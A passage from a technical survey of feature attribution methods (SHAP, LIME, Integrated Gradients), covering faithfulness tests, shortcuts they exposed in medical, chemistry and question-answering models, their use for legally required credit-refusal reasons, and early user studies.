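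The other option is to keep the original model. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, did this with networks that predicted death, length of stay and a complication of diabetes from hospital records. They removed the features a method ranked as relevant and measured how far the predicted probability fell, then did the same with the features it ranked as irrelevant. If the method is good, the probability falls a lot when the relevant features are removed and only a little when the irrelevant ones are.

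IG beat LIME in all nine combinations of network and task, and SHAP beat LIME in seven. IG also beat SHAP in seven. LIME did worse than a random ranking in three of the nine, while IG and SHAP never did. But the researchers gave LIME only 200 altered copies per prediction, so some of its errors may have been sampling noise. More copies would have made LIME slower. The researchers estimated that explaining all 137,778 mortality predictions would already take 64 hours with LIME and 300 with Kernel SHAP.

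Keeping the original network tests the model that the attributions explain, but that model then runs on incomplete records unlike those it learned from. A large fall in the prediction may partly reflect how the network handles such records.

### Predictions rebuilt from attributions

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tried to reconstruct a model's predictions from its explanations. For each feature, they plotted the attributions against the feature's values and averaged the attributions in 20 bins to make a curve. To predict a new row's score, they read each feature's curve at that row's value and added the results to a constant. If the explanations are good, this total should be close to the model's own prediction.

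The researchers ran tests on 13 real datasets, using random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support-vector machines. They also tested partial dependence, which sets a feature to the same value in every row and averages the predictions. The table gives the average $R^2$ against the models' predictions on unseen data, where 1 is a perfect match. For the last column, they multiplied each curve by the number that gave the best fit.

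| | Original curves | Rescaled curves |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Partial dependence | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| LIME | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Averages of the model's own predictions | not comparable | 0.78 |

LIME gained most from rescaling because its ridge penalty makes its curves too flat. Even after rescaling, it scored below the control in the last row, which uses the same bins without attributions. SHAP beat partial dependence only when features were correlated. On synthetic data with independent features, partial dependence was slightly better, as the researchers' theory predicts.

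The test measures how well attributions describe a model's average behaviour, so it puts LIME at a disadvantage if a user only wants to describe the model near one input. Averaging within bins can hide errors in individual explanations, and adding one curve per feature can't reproduce interactions between features. Selbæk and Hammer did not test IG.

They also tested the metrics that other researchers use to compare explanations, by damaging explanations and checking whether the original or the damaged version scored better. The original scored better in 98% of cases on faithfulness correlation, which compares attributions with the effects of replacing features. On two metrics that reward concentrating the attribution on a few features, the damaged version scored better about two-thirds of the time. A method can therefore do well on a published benchmark because its explanations concentrate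 on a few features, even if they are wrong.

### Which method suits which model

SHAP is usually more faithful than LIME for non-linear models of tabular data. Katakam's tests on neural networks support this, as do Selbæk and Hammer's tests on a mix of models that includes boosted trees, for which SHAP is most popular. LIME's sampling noise has little effect on either result, since both studies used 1,000 perturbed copies for at most 57 features.

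LIME can match or beat SHAP on models that are close to linear. It also has an advantage when the user wants to know the effect of a small change and turns off its binning, as in the simulated loans. This agrees with the earlier tests by Bilodeau and colleagues, whose impossibility theorem covers SHAP and IG.

IG did best of the three on hospital records, but it was behind SHAP on Katakam's tables and behind LIME on the linear one. It can't explain tree-based models. The watermark study gives little reason to trust IG or Gradient SHAP to find shortcuts in image networks, including the ones researchers have reported in real medical models. SHAP's advantage over LIME on faithfulness is therefore real but less consistent than its advantage on stability, and IG's advantage on faithfulness depends heavily on the data.

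## What attributions revealed in working models

Researchers have also run attribution methods on models without a planted shortcut, and sometimes found faults that ordinary accuracy tests had missed. Because no one knows in advance what these models rely on, an odd attribution could mean that either the model or the attribution is wrong. Most of these findings therefore depend on a second test that doesn't use attributions, such as changing the input and running the model again.

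### Finds from the first Integrated Gradients paper

In the paper that introduced IG, Sundararajan and colleagues tried it on a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein. The network's inputs describe each atom and each pair of atoms. In one version of the network, several atoms in the same molecule got identical attributions even though they were bonded to different atoms. This was suspicious because an atom's neighbours affect how it behaves.

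The researchers then examined the network's design and found that its layers didn't fully mix the information about atoms with the information about pairs. All atoms of the same element with the same number of each type of bond therefore contributed identically to the output. This is strong confirmation, since anyone can check it by reading the design.

The same paper describes a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, such as a number, a date, or yes or no. Most attributions matched familiar rules, such as "how many" indicating a number. They also suggested a new rule, that "total number" indicates one too. But in a question about whether the basketball player Charles Oakley had played more minutes than Robert Parish, the network used "charles" as a cue for a yes/no answer. The researchers called this an undesirable correlation but reported no follow-up test. They could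 have swapped in another name and checked whether the network's confidence in a yes/no answer fell.

IG's other results in the paper were less surprising. On a retinal scan, the attributions clustered around visible lesions, with positive values at the edges and negative values inside. In an English-to-German translation, "morning" got most of the credit for "Morgen". Such results are reassuring, but they are weak evidence that the attributions are faithful to the model, since even an edge detector that ignores the model can highlight the right objects.

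### Questions that models barely read

In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) tested the leads from their attributions much more thoroughly. They applied IG to three question-answering networks, one each for images, tables and passages of text. For the image network, the baseline was the same image with an empty question, so IG divided the credit among the question's words alone.

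One question was "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?" The network correctly answered "very", but IG gave most of the credit to a few words such as "how" and "bricks". If the network was ignoring "symmetrical", replacing that word shouldn't change the answer. The researchers asked how spherical the bricks were, and then how fast the bricks were speaking, and the answer was still "very".

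"Did the Model Understand the Question?" reports the same weakness across the dataset. When the subject of a question was replaced with an unrelated noun that usually got little attribution, such as "childhood" or "tweet", the network gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. The network kept 44.3% of its accuracy with no question at all, by guessing from the image, and more than half when "color" was the only word left in the question.

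For their main test, the researchers added phrases to questions without changing the questions' meaning. They built some, such as "in not a lot of words", from words with high attributions, and others, such as "tell me", from words with low attributions. In the table's accuracy figures, a question counts as wrong if any phrase in the group led to a wrong answer.

| | Image questions | Table questions |
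|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 61.1% | 33.5% |
| With phrases built from low-attribution words | 46.9% | 27.1% |
| With phrases built from high-attribution words | 19% | 3.3% |

The low-attribution phrases, which serve as a control, also did some harm, but the phrases chosen with IG did far more. The comparison for table questions is slightly unfair because it uses four high-attribution phrases and only two low-attribution ones. However, two of the four were enough to cut accuracy to 5.6%.

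The table network answers a question by choosing a series of operations to run on the table. Asked which nation had earned the most gold medals, it chose an operation that picks the first row, and IG traced that choice to the word "gold". The answer was right only because the table listed the nations in order of rank. The network's accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23% on test data with altered tables.

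For text passages, the researchers used IG to predict when an existing attack would succeed. Robin Jia and Percy Liang had shown in 2017 that adding an irrelevant sentence to a passage could fool this type of network. Mudrakarta and colleagues expected the attack to fail more often if the added sentence lacked a noun or adjective from the question that was important according to IG. In 1,000 cases, it failed 63% of the time when such a word was missing and 40% of the time otherwise. The difference is moderate, but the test has the advantage that the researchers hadn't written the sentences to suit their theory.

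Other papers found similar weaknesses. *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights* (2020) used IG to write questions that image models answered wrongly, and warned that blind people who relied on such models could have accidents. In *Applying Multilingual Models to Question Answering (QA)* (2022), IG gave high attributions to full stops and commas in a model that judges whether a question is answerable. Replacing them with question marks often lowered the model's confidence. This is weaker evidence, because so much odd punctuation might also lower the confidence of a model that didn't rely on full stops.

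The results show that the words to which IG gave high attribution were often the ones that affected the networks' outputs. All these models are old, so the results provide little evidence about the weaknesses of current systems.

### Molecule classifiers that learned the wrong rule

Drug researchers want to know which parts of a molecule make it bind to a protein, and an accurate network might reveal them. McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, using real molecules but invented labels. For example, they counted a molecule as "binding" if it contained three particular chemical groups. They trained networks on 16 such rules and used IG to see which atoms the networks relied on.

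IG needs a neutral baseline, and the researchers chose a blank molecule with every feature set to zero. A network might not treat this molecule as neutral, so they added the blank molecule to the training data and labelled it "binding" half the time. The networks learned to give it a score of 0.5.

The researchers then measured how well the attributions picked out the atoms in each rule, where a score of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0.5 a random one. The table shows results for one of their two types of network. The last rule is a hypothesis about what makes molecules bind to ADRB2, a protein that some asthma drugs act on.

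| Rule for "binding" | Network's AUROC | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|
| Naphthalene | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 1.0 | 0.77 |
| Primary amine, ether and phenyl | 0.995 | 0.70 |
| Carbon ring joined to a charged amine by two carbons | 1.0 | 0.11 |

A low attribution score could mean that the network had learned the wrong rule or that IG's attributions were inaccurate. To find out which, the researchers altered molecules at the atoms that had unexpectedly high attributions. The network gave one molecule that satisfied the amine, ether and phenyl rule a 97% probability of binding. After a small change, the molecule still satisfied the rule, but the predicted probability fell to 20%. For the ADRB2 rule, IG consistently highlighted only the charged amine. A molecule altered to break the rule still got a probability of 99.5%, almost the same as before.

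They found at least one successful alteration for every rule whose attribution score wasn't high, so these networks had indeed learned something other than the rule. This is less convincing as a test of IG itself, because the researchers searched for the alterations by hand and didn't report how often changes to low-attribution atoms would also have fooled the networks. The question-answering study included that kind of control for its phrases.

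The networks went wrong because the rules weren't the only pattern in the data. Chemists don't choose molecules at random, so some fragments tend to occur together, and a network can rely on one in place of another. Sundar and Colwell (2020), in *Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening*, studied this with another kind of model and an attribution method that doesn't need gradients. They added inactive molecules that shared fragments with the active ones, which made the attributions less likely to miss a fragment that belonged to the rule. Fragments wrongly got credit mostly because of correlations in the data, much like the lender's duplicate income column.

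Real drug data has no known rule to check attributions against. *Meaningful machine learning models and machine-learned pharmacophores from fragment screening campaigns* (2022) compared attributions with the layout of the binding site and with notes experts had made before the models existed. The attributions agreed with the experts' judgement. This suggests that the models had learned real chemistry, but it helps little in the more interesting cases, where a model relies on something the experts hadn't noticed.

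### X-ray models that used marks outside the lungs

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks on similar data. The positive images came from publications and websites, and the negative images from a single American hospital, so the networks could use any consistent difference between the two sources as a shortcut.

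The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their performance on X-rays from hospitals in and around Valencia, Spain. Simpler models had the same problem. It also persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. These results suggested that the networks were using shortcuts, but didn't show which ones.

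The researchers used saliency maps, which are attributions drawn over an image, to find features the model might rely on. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, the outline of the heart, and the markers that label the left or right side of the body. The style of these markers differed between the two sources of images.

The researchers then tested the markers by swapping them between positive and negative images. A marker typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of negative images lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size, as a control, had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the shoulder region to the top of an image also raised the predicted odds, which supported another lead from the maps. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

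Here, tests on data from outside hospitals revealed the problem before anyone looked at a map, and the maps then helped locate it. Maps are still useful because such tests can miss a shortcut that exists in both datasets. The researchers found, for example, that networks could recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from either dataset. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both sets of hospitals, a network could use sex as a cue and still pass the outside test.

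Saliency maps can also miss shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a different approach, training a separate model to detect each suspected shortcut. It found that differences in sharpness and contrast distinguished positive from negative images in COVIDx, a widely available set of COVID-19 X-rays. Sharpness and contrast are properties of the whole image, so a map of the regions a network relies on could easily miss them.

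It is unclear whether the flawed networks affected any patients. Imaging Technology News reported that multiple hospitals had installed at least one of them, COVID-Net, but possibly only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", because doctors usually relied on laboratory tests.

### Surgery warnings and a simpler model of falls

Attributions can also help people use a working model or build a better one. In *Explainable machine-learning predictions for the prevention of hypoxaemia during surgery*, Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2018) developed a system that warns anaesthetists when a patient's blood oxygen is likely to fall and uses SHAP to show which factors raised the predicted risk. They estimated that if anaesthetists currently anticipate 15% of these events, they could anticipate 30% with the system's help.

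That figure is a projection, not a count of events prevented in operating theatres. The University of Washington (2018) said the system needed further refinement before hospitals could use it. Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, found that SHAP had become the main explanation method in their field, but hospitals still rarely used the models at the bedside.

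The 2018 paper also described its results as insights into how characteristics of a patient or procedure change the risk, but SHAP shows only how they change the model's prediction.

Yan and Tsaftaris (2026) used SHAP on a random forest to improve a simpler model, a Cox regression. The goal was to predict which people aged 50 or over would have a fall or a related injury within a year, using the records of 220,341 patients in and around Edinburgh. Doctors usually prefer Cox regression for such predictions because it is easy to inspect, but someone has to decide which features to include and how to combine them. The researchers used the random forest's SHAP attributions to decide which features to drop from the Cox model, which to fit with curves instead of straight lines, and which interacted.

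They tested the result on the fifth of the patients they had set aside. The C-index in the table is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the model gave the higher risk to the one who fell sooner. A calibration slope of 1 means the predicted risks are neither too extreme nor too moderate.

| | C-index | Parameters | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 features, ordinary Cox model | 0.715 | 73 | 0.961 |
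| 59 features, with SHAP's guidance | 0.719 | 70 | 0.962 |
| 409 features, ordinary Cox model | 0.713 | 423 | 0.846 |
| 409 features, with SHAP's guidance | 0.722 | 129 | 0.952 |

The gain was real but tiny with 59 features, at about four more correctly ordered pairs per thousand. With 409 features, the guided model was more accurate, better calibrated and less than a third of the size. The method therefore seems most useful when there are too many features to sort through by hand.

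This use of attributions doesn't depend on whether SHAP described the forest faithfully. If its suggestions had been bad, the new Cox model would have done worse on the patients set aside for testing. Those patients came from the same region and period as the others, so the test doesn't show how well the model would work in other regions or periods. The method also worked on three public datasets, which supports the method but not this particular model of falls.

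### Faults and drift inside companies

Companies publish fewer details. The company that used heatmaps to check its smile detector, one of those Bhatt and colleagues interviewed, also had a model for detecting raised cheeks. Its engineers found that this model relied on the mouth. People usually raise their cheeks when they smile, and the company had trained both models on the same videos, so the model could use the mouth as a shortcut. Bhatt and colleagues report no further test, such as covering the mouth in a few videos.

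The company responded by dividing the work into steps that people could inspect. To detect drowsiness, it trained a separate network for each sign, such as closed eyes or yawning, and combined their outputs in a simple model. Engineers could then see which signs had led to a warning without applying an attribution method to the final step.

Other interviewees wanted to use attributions to monitor models after release, when new inputs can drift away from the training data. One organisation could already measure how much each feature had drifted, but wanted to know which changes mattered to the model. Attributions could help, because a large shift in a feature that the model hardly uses would barely change its attributions. The organisation hoped to use them this way but was not yet doing so.

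The results of such monitoring would depend on the choice of background data. Suppose the average income of a lender's applicants falls from 40,000 to 36,000, and its linear model adds half a point of risk for every thousand of income lost. If the background data stays the same, the average attribution of income rises from 0 to $-0.5 \times (36 - 40) = +2$, which could trigger an alert. If the lender updates the background data to match its new applicants, the average stays at 0, which hides the drift.

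Attributions also can't reveal a change in how the features relate to the outcome. If a recession made people with average incomes twice as likely to default, their scores and attributions would stay the same. The lender would discover the problem only by comparing the model's predictions with actual defaults.

### The missing failures

In the best of these cases, researchers took a lead from an attribution and confirmed it with a different kind of test. But published successes can't show how often such leads are right, because a team that follows up an odd attribution and finds nothing has little reason to publish. Teams may also never learn that a model has a fault if its attributions look normal.

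The methods' inventors and their close colleagues also produced much of this evidence. Taly, who co-invented IG, worked on the question-answering and molecule studies, and Lee, who co-invented SHAP, worked on the surgery and X-ray studies. Inventors know their methods unusually well and have more reason than most to look for successes, so other users might find fewer faults in models or raise more false alarms. This doesn't make the inventors' findings wrong, and several of their tests had good controls.

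Tests with planted shortcuts can measure both kinds of failure, and the watermark experiments suggest that both are common in image networks. The nearest equivalent for working models would be for teams to record every suspicious attribution before testing it, then publish all the results, including those that did not confirm the suspicion.

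## Attributions as legally required reasons in lending

In the United States, a lender that turns down an application has to tell the applicant why. If a machine-learning model made the decision, the lender needs a way to extract reasons from the model, and many tools for this use SHAP.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to respond within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A lender that refuses credit must give the principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to receive them. Writing that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't specific enough. The requirement was partly meant to educate consumers. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, published in Consumer Compliance Outlook, quotes legislative history from 1976 arguing that consumers would benefit from knowing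 that the problem was, for example, a recent change of job.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, publishes an official commentary on it, *Comment for 1002.9*. Under the commentary, the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, and the lender must include every principal reason, even one that looks odd. If the age of the applicant's car lowered the score, the notice has to include it. But the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. No fixed number of reasons is required, but according to the commentary, more than four are unlikely to help.

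### Why Shapley values suit the rule

Lenders traditionally used scorecards, which give points for each factor and add them up. The commentary describes a way to find the reasons for a low total: compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average points of a reference group, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. If $s_j(x_j)$ is the number of points for factor $j$, the shortfall is

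$$\mathbb{E}[s_j(X_j)] - s_j(x_j).$$

This is the SHAP value with its sign reversed, if SHAP uses marginal removal and the reference group as its background data. A scorecard has no interactions between factors, so each factor adds the same amount regardless of the order in which they are added. SHAP extends the calculation to boosted trees and neural networks, which have interactions.

That match probably explains part of SHAP's appeal to lenders. LIME has no setting for the reference group, and its coefficients needn't add up to the gap between the applicant's score and that group's. Integrated Gradients can make the comparison, but it gives every input zero credit in tree models. Marginal removal also seems better suited than conditional removal to the requirement to report only factors that the lender scored, because conditional removal can credit a column that the model doesn't use.

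### From attributions to reason codes

A reason code is a standard statement, such as "insufficient number of credit references", that a lender can print on a notice. Producing one from a model takes five steps:

1. Choose a reference group.
2. Compute the applicant's attributions relative to that group.
3. Add up the attributions of closely related features.
4. Discard anything that helped the applicant, and rank the rest.
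5. Translate the top few into reason codes.

Suppose a linear model adds up points of risk, and a lender uses it to refuse this applicant:

| Feature | Points of risk | Applicant | Average, all applicants | Average, approved applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $-0.5$ per thousand | 30,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 |
| Card balances, as a share of the limit | $+0.2$ per percentage point | 70% | 40% | 35% |
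| Payments 30 days late | $+3$ each | 2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Payments 60 days late | $+8$ each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Years of credit history | $-0.4$ per year | 15 | 10 | 12.5 |

As in the earlier lending example, each attribution is the weight times the applicant's distance from the average, which gives income $+5$ relative to all applicants and $+10$ relative to approved ones. The two kinds of late payment belong together, so the lender adds them up:

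| Possible reason | Relative to all applicants | Relative to approved applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | $+3 + 4 = +7$ | $+4.2 + 4.8 = +9$ |
| Card balances | $+6$ | $+7$ |
| Income | $+5$ | $+10$ |
| Length of credit history | $-2$ | $-1$ |

The main reason is late payments in the first comparison and income in the second. Income moves from last place to first because approved applicants differ from the rest mostly in income. The ranking also depends on how the lender groups inputs. If the lender had kept the two kinds of late payment separate, card balances would have come first in the comparison with all applicants.

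A notice that listed all three reasons would be the same either way. But a model with hundreds of features has many more candidates for the four places, so the choice of reference group can determine which reasons appear.

The commentary names two acceptable reference groups: all applicants, and applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. It also accepts any other method that gives substantially similar results. The set of all approved applicants is neither of these groups, and the example shows that using it can give a different answer. A lender that prefers this comparison would need to check how often the resulting reasons differ from those obtained with the named groups.

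The last step also involves judgement. Regulation B's sample notices include a checklist of common reasons, but these are only illustrations and may not suit every lender, according to the copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile. Some refusals don't come from the model. If a lender automatically rejects anyone with a bankruptcy, the notice must give the bankruptcy as the reason, and attributions for the model's output won't show it.

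### The FinRegLab study

FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, and researchers at Stanford ran the most detailed public test of these tools on credit models. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) used records from one of the three national credit bureaus to predict which credit card applicants would default within two years. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on 44 features, and an XGBoost model and a larger neural network on 652.

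They then picked 3,000 applicants whom the XGBoost model gave more than a 10% chance of default, and treated them as refused. Five technology companies named the four features that contributed most to each refusal. The researchers did the same with four open-source set-ups, for a total of nine tools. Four tools ranked features by SHAP value, two ranked them by absolute SHAP value, and three used LIME.

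Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers tested fidelity, their term for faithfulness, in two indirect ways. In the first test, they looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four named features. If those features drove the refusal, the model should refuse that applicant too. In the second, they moved the four features in a favourable direction, where possible, and measured the change in the predicted chance of default. They repeated both tests with four features chosen at random.

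| | Lookalikes approved, complex models | Change in predicted default, complex models | Lookalikes approved, logistic regression | Change in predicted default, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, ranked with signs | 4% | $-4$ points | 9% | $-7$ points |
| LIME | 28% | $+1$ point | 18% | $-12$ points |
| Random features | 33% | 0 | 27% | $+1$ point |

On the complex models, SHAP did far better than LIME, which barely beat random choice on lookalikes and did slightly worse than random when the features were changed. On the logistic regression, changing the features LIME picked lowered the predicted risk more than changing the ones SHAP picked. This fits the earlier evidence that LIME does well on models that are close to linear, particularly at predicting the effect of a change.

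The comparison isn't entirely fair to LIME, because two of its three versions ignored signs and so could name a feature that helped the applicant, which is useless as a reason for refusal. The two SHAP tools that ignored signs also performed worse on the complex models. But signs can't explain the whole gap, because the approval rate for lookalikes on those models was 20% with even the best LIME version and 6% with the worst of the four SHAP tools that used signs.

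A tool can also pass the lookalike test by naming a feature that merely correlates with the one the model used. For example, two people with the same number of 30-day late payments probably have similar numbers of 60-day ones. To check for this, the researchers changed each named feature's closest correlate. On the complex models, the features named by the signed SHAP tools always had more effect than their correlates, while those named by LIME did so only 56% of the time.

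### Different tools, different reasons

Good fidelity didn't guarantee that two tools would name the same features. The researchers counted how many of the four features each pair of tools had in common for the same applicant and the same model:

| | Logistic regression | Complex models |
|---|---|---|
| Two signed SHAP tools | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Two LIME tools | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Any two tools | 1.8 | 0.7 |

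So an applicant refused by a complex model could get two SHAP lists of four reasons that share fewer than two. Even on the logistic regression, where SHAP needs almost no computation, the signed tools shared only 2.4 reasons on average. Much of that disagreement probably comes from choices such as the reference data and which features a tool may report. One company, for example, considered only continuous features whose effect on risk never changed direction.

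Blattner and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement between good tools disappears after allowing for related features. Their counts support this only partly. Sorting features into 14 types of information, such as credit limit or severe delinquency, raised the overlap between signed SHAP tools from 1.8 to 2.3 on the complex models. Sorting them into just four loan products raised it to 3.1, but agreement means little with so few categories, and the same sorting raised LIME's overlap from 0.3 to 2.4. Correlations between features support the conclusion more strongly. Features that two signed SHAP tools named in the same position had an average correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.17 for random pairs.

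Regulation B permits such differences because it allows more than one method. They would still matter to an applicant who wanted to know which item on a credit report to check for errors.

The study does not extend to the notices themselves. The credit bureau required the researchers to hide the names of some features, so nobody could translate the results into reason codes. The models had also gone through less testing and revision than a lender's own would.

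### What the authorities require now

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB addressed credit refusals based on complex algorithms. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the circular means that a lender can't excuse a failure to give reasons by arguing that its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. Blattner and colleagues note that the CFPB also reminded lenders to validate the accuracy of methods that explain a model by approximating it, but did not specify how. A 2023 circular covered how to use the sample forms properly.

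The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, among 67 documents it withdrew that day (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The National Consumer Law Center, which supports consumers' lawyers, argues that these lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court, and explains how (NCLC 2025).

Even with the guidance withdrawn, the regulation still requires lenders to give specific reasons, and the commentary still requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender scored. A lender whose SHAP values identify the wrong features would still have a compliance problem, even though the CFPB no longer explicitly reminds lenders to validate them.

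Banking supervisors are concerned instead with whether a bank understands its own models. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), which the Bank for International Settlements published but does not officially endorse, warns that explanations from methods such as SHAP and LIME can be inaccurate or unstable. It suggests that supervisors could require banks to use inherently explainable models for critical activities, or at least sufficiently informative explanation methods. A complex model may need more than one such method.

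They would also let banks use some models that fall slightly short of the standard for explanations, if the models perform significantly better than simpler ones. In return, banks would need safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and a way to shut the model down quickly. This might satisfy a supervisor worried about bad loans, but it wouldn't help an American lender that still has to give a refused applicant specific reasons.

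In case C-203/22, a mobile-phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in February 2025 that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula alone would not be enough, but the company might satisfy the requirement by telling the customer how much different data would have changed the result. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation of an AI system's role in certain high-risk decisions, including ones based on credit scores, and of the main elements of the decision.

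### Reasons and advice

The court's suggestion differs from an attribution and can give a different answer. Suppose the applicant in the worked example missed approval by 10 points. Paying card balances down from 70% of the limit to 20% would make up exactly those 10 points. Earning another 20,000 a year would also work, but the applicant can't undo the late payments. Card balances ranked second in one comparison and last in the other, so an applicant who treated the top reason as advice would start with the wrong factor.

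The problem is worse in complex models. When Blattner and colleagues changed the four features named by a signed SHAP tool, an average of only 13% of refused applicants crossed the approval threshold. They also asked companies to find changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. The suggestions averaged seven or eight changes for most approaches on the simple models, but 62 on XGBoost and 137 on the larger neural network, which is too many to list in a letter. Even a short list can fail if changing one feature affects another, as when someone pays off a credit card with a personal loan.

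Defenders of attributions can reply that American law requires lenders to give reasons, not advice. The commentary supports them, since a lender that doesn't have to explain how a factor counted doesn't have to explain how to improve it either. Reasons are also useful even when they don't tell an applicant what to change. An applicant who has never paid late but sees "late payments" on a notice can dispute the credit report. An unexpected reason might also expose discrimination.

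This reply answers the legal question better than the practical one. People who hoped in 1976 that notices would educate consumers presumably wanted applicants to learn something they could act on, and many applicants will read a list of reasons as a list of things to fix. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that a statement such as "your mortgage would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower" may serve ordinary consumers better. A lender can add such a statement to the required reasons if it runs the model and confirms that a small change would have led to approval.

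### Models that need no attribution method

A lender can avoid some of these problems by choosing a model that people can read directly, such as a generalised additive model, which replaces each straight line in a linear model with a curve. The contribution of income is the height of its curve at the applicant's income minus the average height for the reference group. This calculation has no sampling noise, and the model has no hidden interactions whose effects must be divided among the inputs.

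The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. In the FinRegLab study, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.820 and XGBoost 0.871, which means XGBoost was noticeably better at ranking defaulters as riskier than other borrowers. But XGBoost also used about 15 times as many features, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of choosing a readable model.

The companies' own models suggest that making a model interpretable can reduce its performance by less than this. One company built a model designed for interpretability from just 20 features. The study doesn't match the scores to companies, but the lowest of the six was 0.844. This model therefore closed at least 47% of the gap between the logistic regression and XGBoost, with fewer than half the features of the logistic regression. Its design is proprietary, so it is hard to judge how readable it was.

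Even with an interpretable model, someone must still choose the reference group. The model in the worked example was linear and all its weights were visible, but the main reason for refusal changed from late payments to income when the reference group changed.

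## Experiments with people who use the explanations

An accurate attribution can still be useless to the loan officer, doctor or engineer who reads it. Researchers have tested whether explanations help by giving them to people and measuring whether those people trust the model, can predict what it will do, or make better decisions with it. An explanation can improve one of these outcomes without improving another, as when a plot makes a doctor trust a model more but doesn't make the diagnosis more accurate.

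Doctors who see a model's prediction and a SHAP plot may do better than doctors who see neither, but the prediction alone could account for the whole gain. To measure what the explanation adds, a study needs a group that sees only the prediction, and many studies don't have one.

### Noticing a bad model

When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, they deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. Every wolf in its 20 training photographs had snow behind it and no husky did, so the classifier called almost any animal in snow a wolf. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Two of the predictions were wrong, one for a husky in snow and one for a wolf without it. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then saw LIME's explanations for the same photographs and answered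 again.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Trust fell, as it should have, and more students understood the fault. But the study only compared the students' answers before and after they saw LIME's explanations. Some might have noticed the snow on a second look without LIME, although that probably wouldn't account for all 13 who changed their answers. Snow is also easy to recognise once LIME has highlighted it, unlike the blurred backgrounds in Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 study.

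Ribeiro and colleagues ran two more experiments with crowd workers, using the classifier that relied on irrelevant words to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. In one, workers chose between this classifier and a version trained without many of those words. The original scored 94% on newsgroup posts, against 88.6% for the other version, but 57.3% on religious and atheist websites, against 69%. Most workers who saw explanations of a few posts picked the version that did better on the websites, whereas choosing by newsgroup score would have meant picking the original.

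In the other experiment, workers deleted words that appeared in LIME's explanations but seemed irrelevant to religion, and the researchers retrained the classifier without them. After three rounds, which took about 11 minutes in total, accuracy on the websites had improved substantially. This result is good evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the explanations. But no comparison group deleted words from an ordinary list, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from LIME.

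### Agreeing with SHAP

People often cite Lundberg and Lee's experiment as evidence that SHAP suits human intuition. Lundberg and Lee told crowd workers the complete rule behind a score and asked them to divide the credit. Thirty people did this for the two-symptom case. Another 52 divided the winnings of three men who got 5, 4 and 0 questions right and together earned one dollar for each question the best of them got right. SHAP divides the 5 dollars into 3, 2 and 0. The workers' most common answers agreed with SHAP much more closely than with the other methods tested, including LIME.

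The two-symptom case is a weak test, because any method that treats the symptoms alike and makes the attributions add up to 2 must give each symptom 1. The story about the three men is more informative. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients, which the researchers didn't test, would give all 5 dollars to the best performer, because he is ahead at every point on the line from zero.

However, neither problem measures how attributions affect people's trust, predictions or decisions. The workers already knew how the score worked and never had to learn anything from an attribution. Lundberg and Lee also report only the most common answer to each problem, and fewer than half of the workers may have given it.

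### Predicting what a model will do

Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues tested whether explanations help people predict a model's output in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023). They recruited 46 people with experience in data science or machine learning, most of whom had never used an explanation method. Each participant saw either LIME or SHAP explanations of a small neural network that classified Boston apartments as low-, medium- or high-priced. The researchers hid the features' names because people in a trial run had relied on what they already knew about features such as crime rates.

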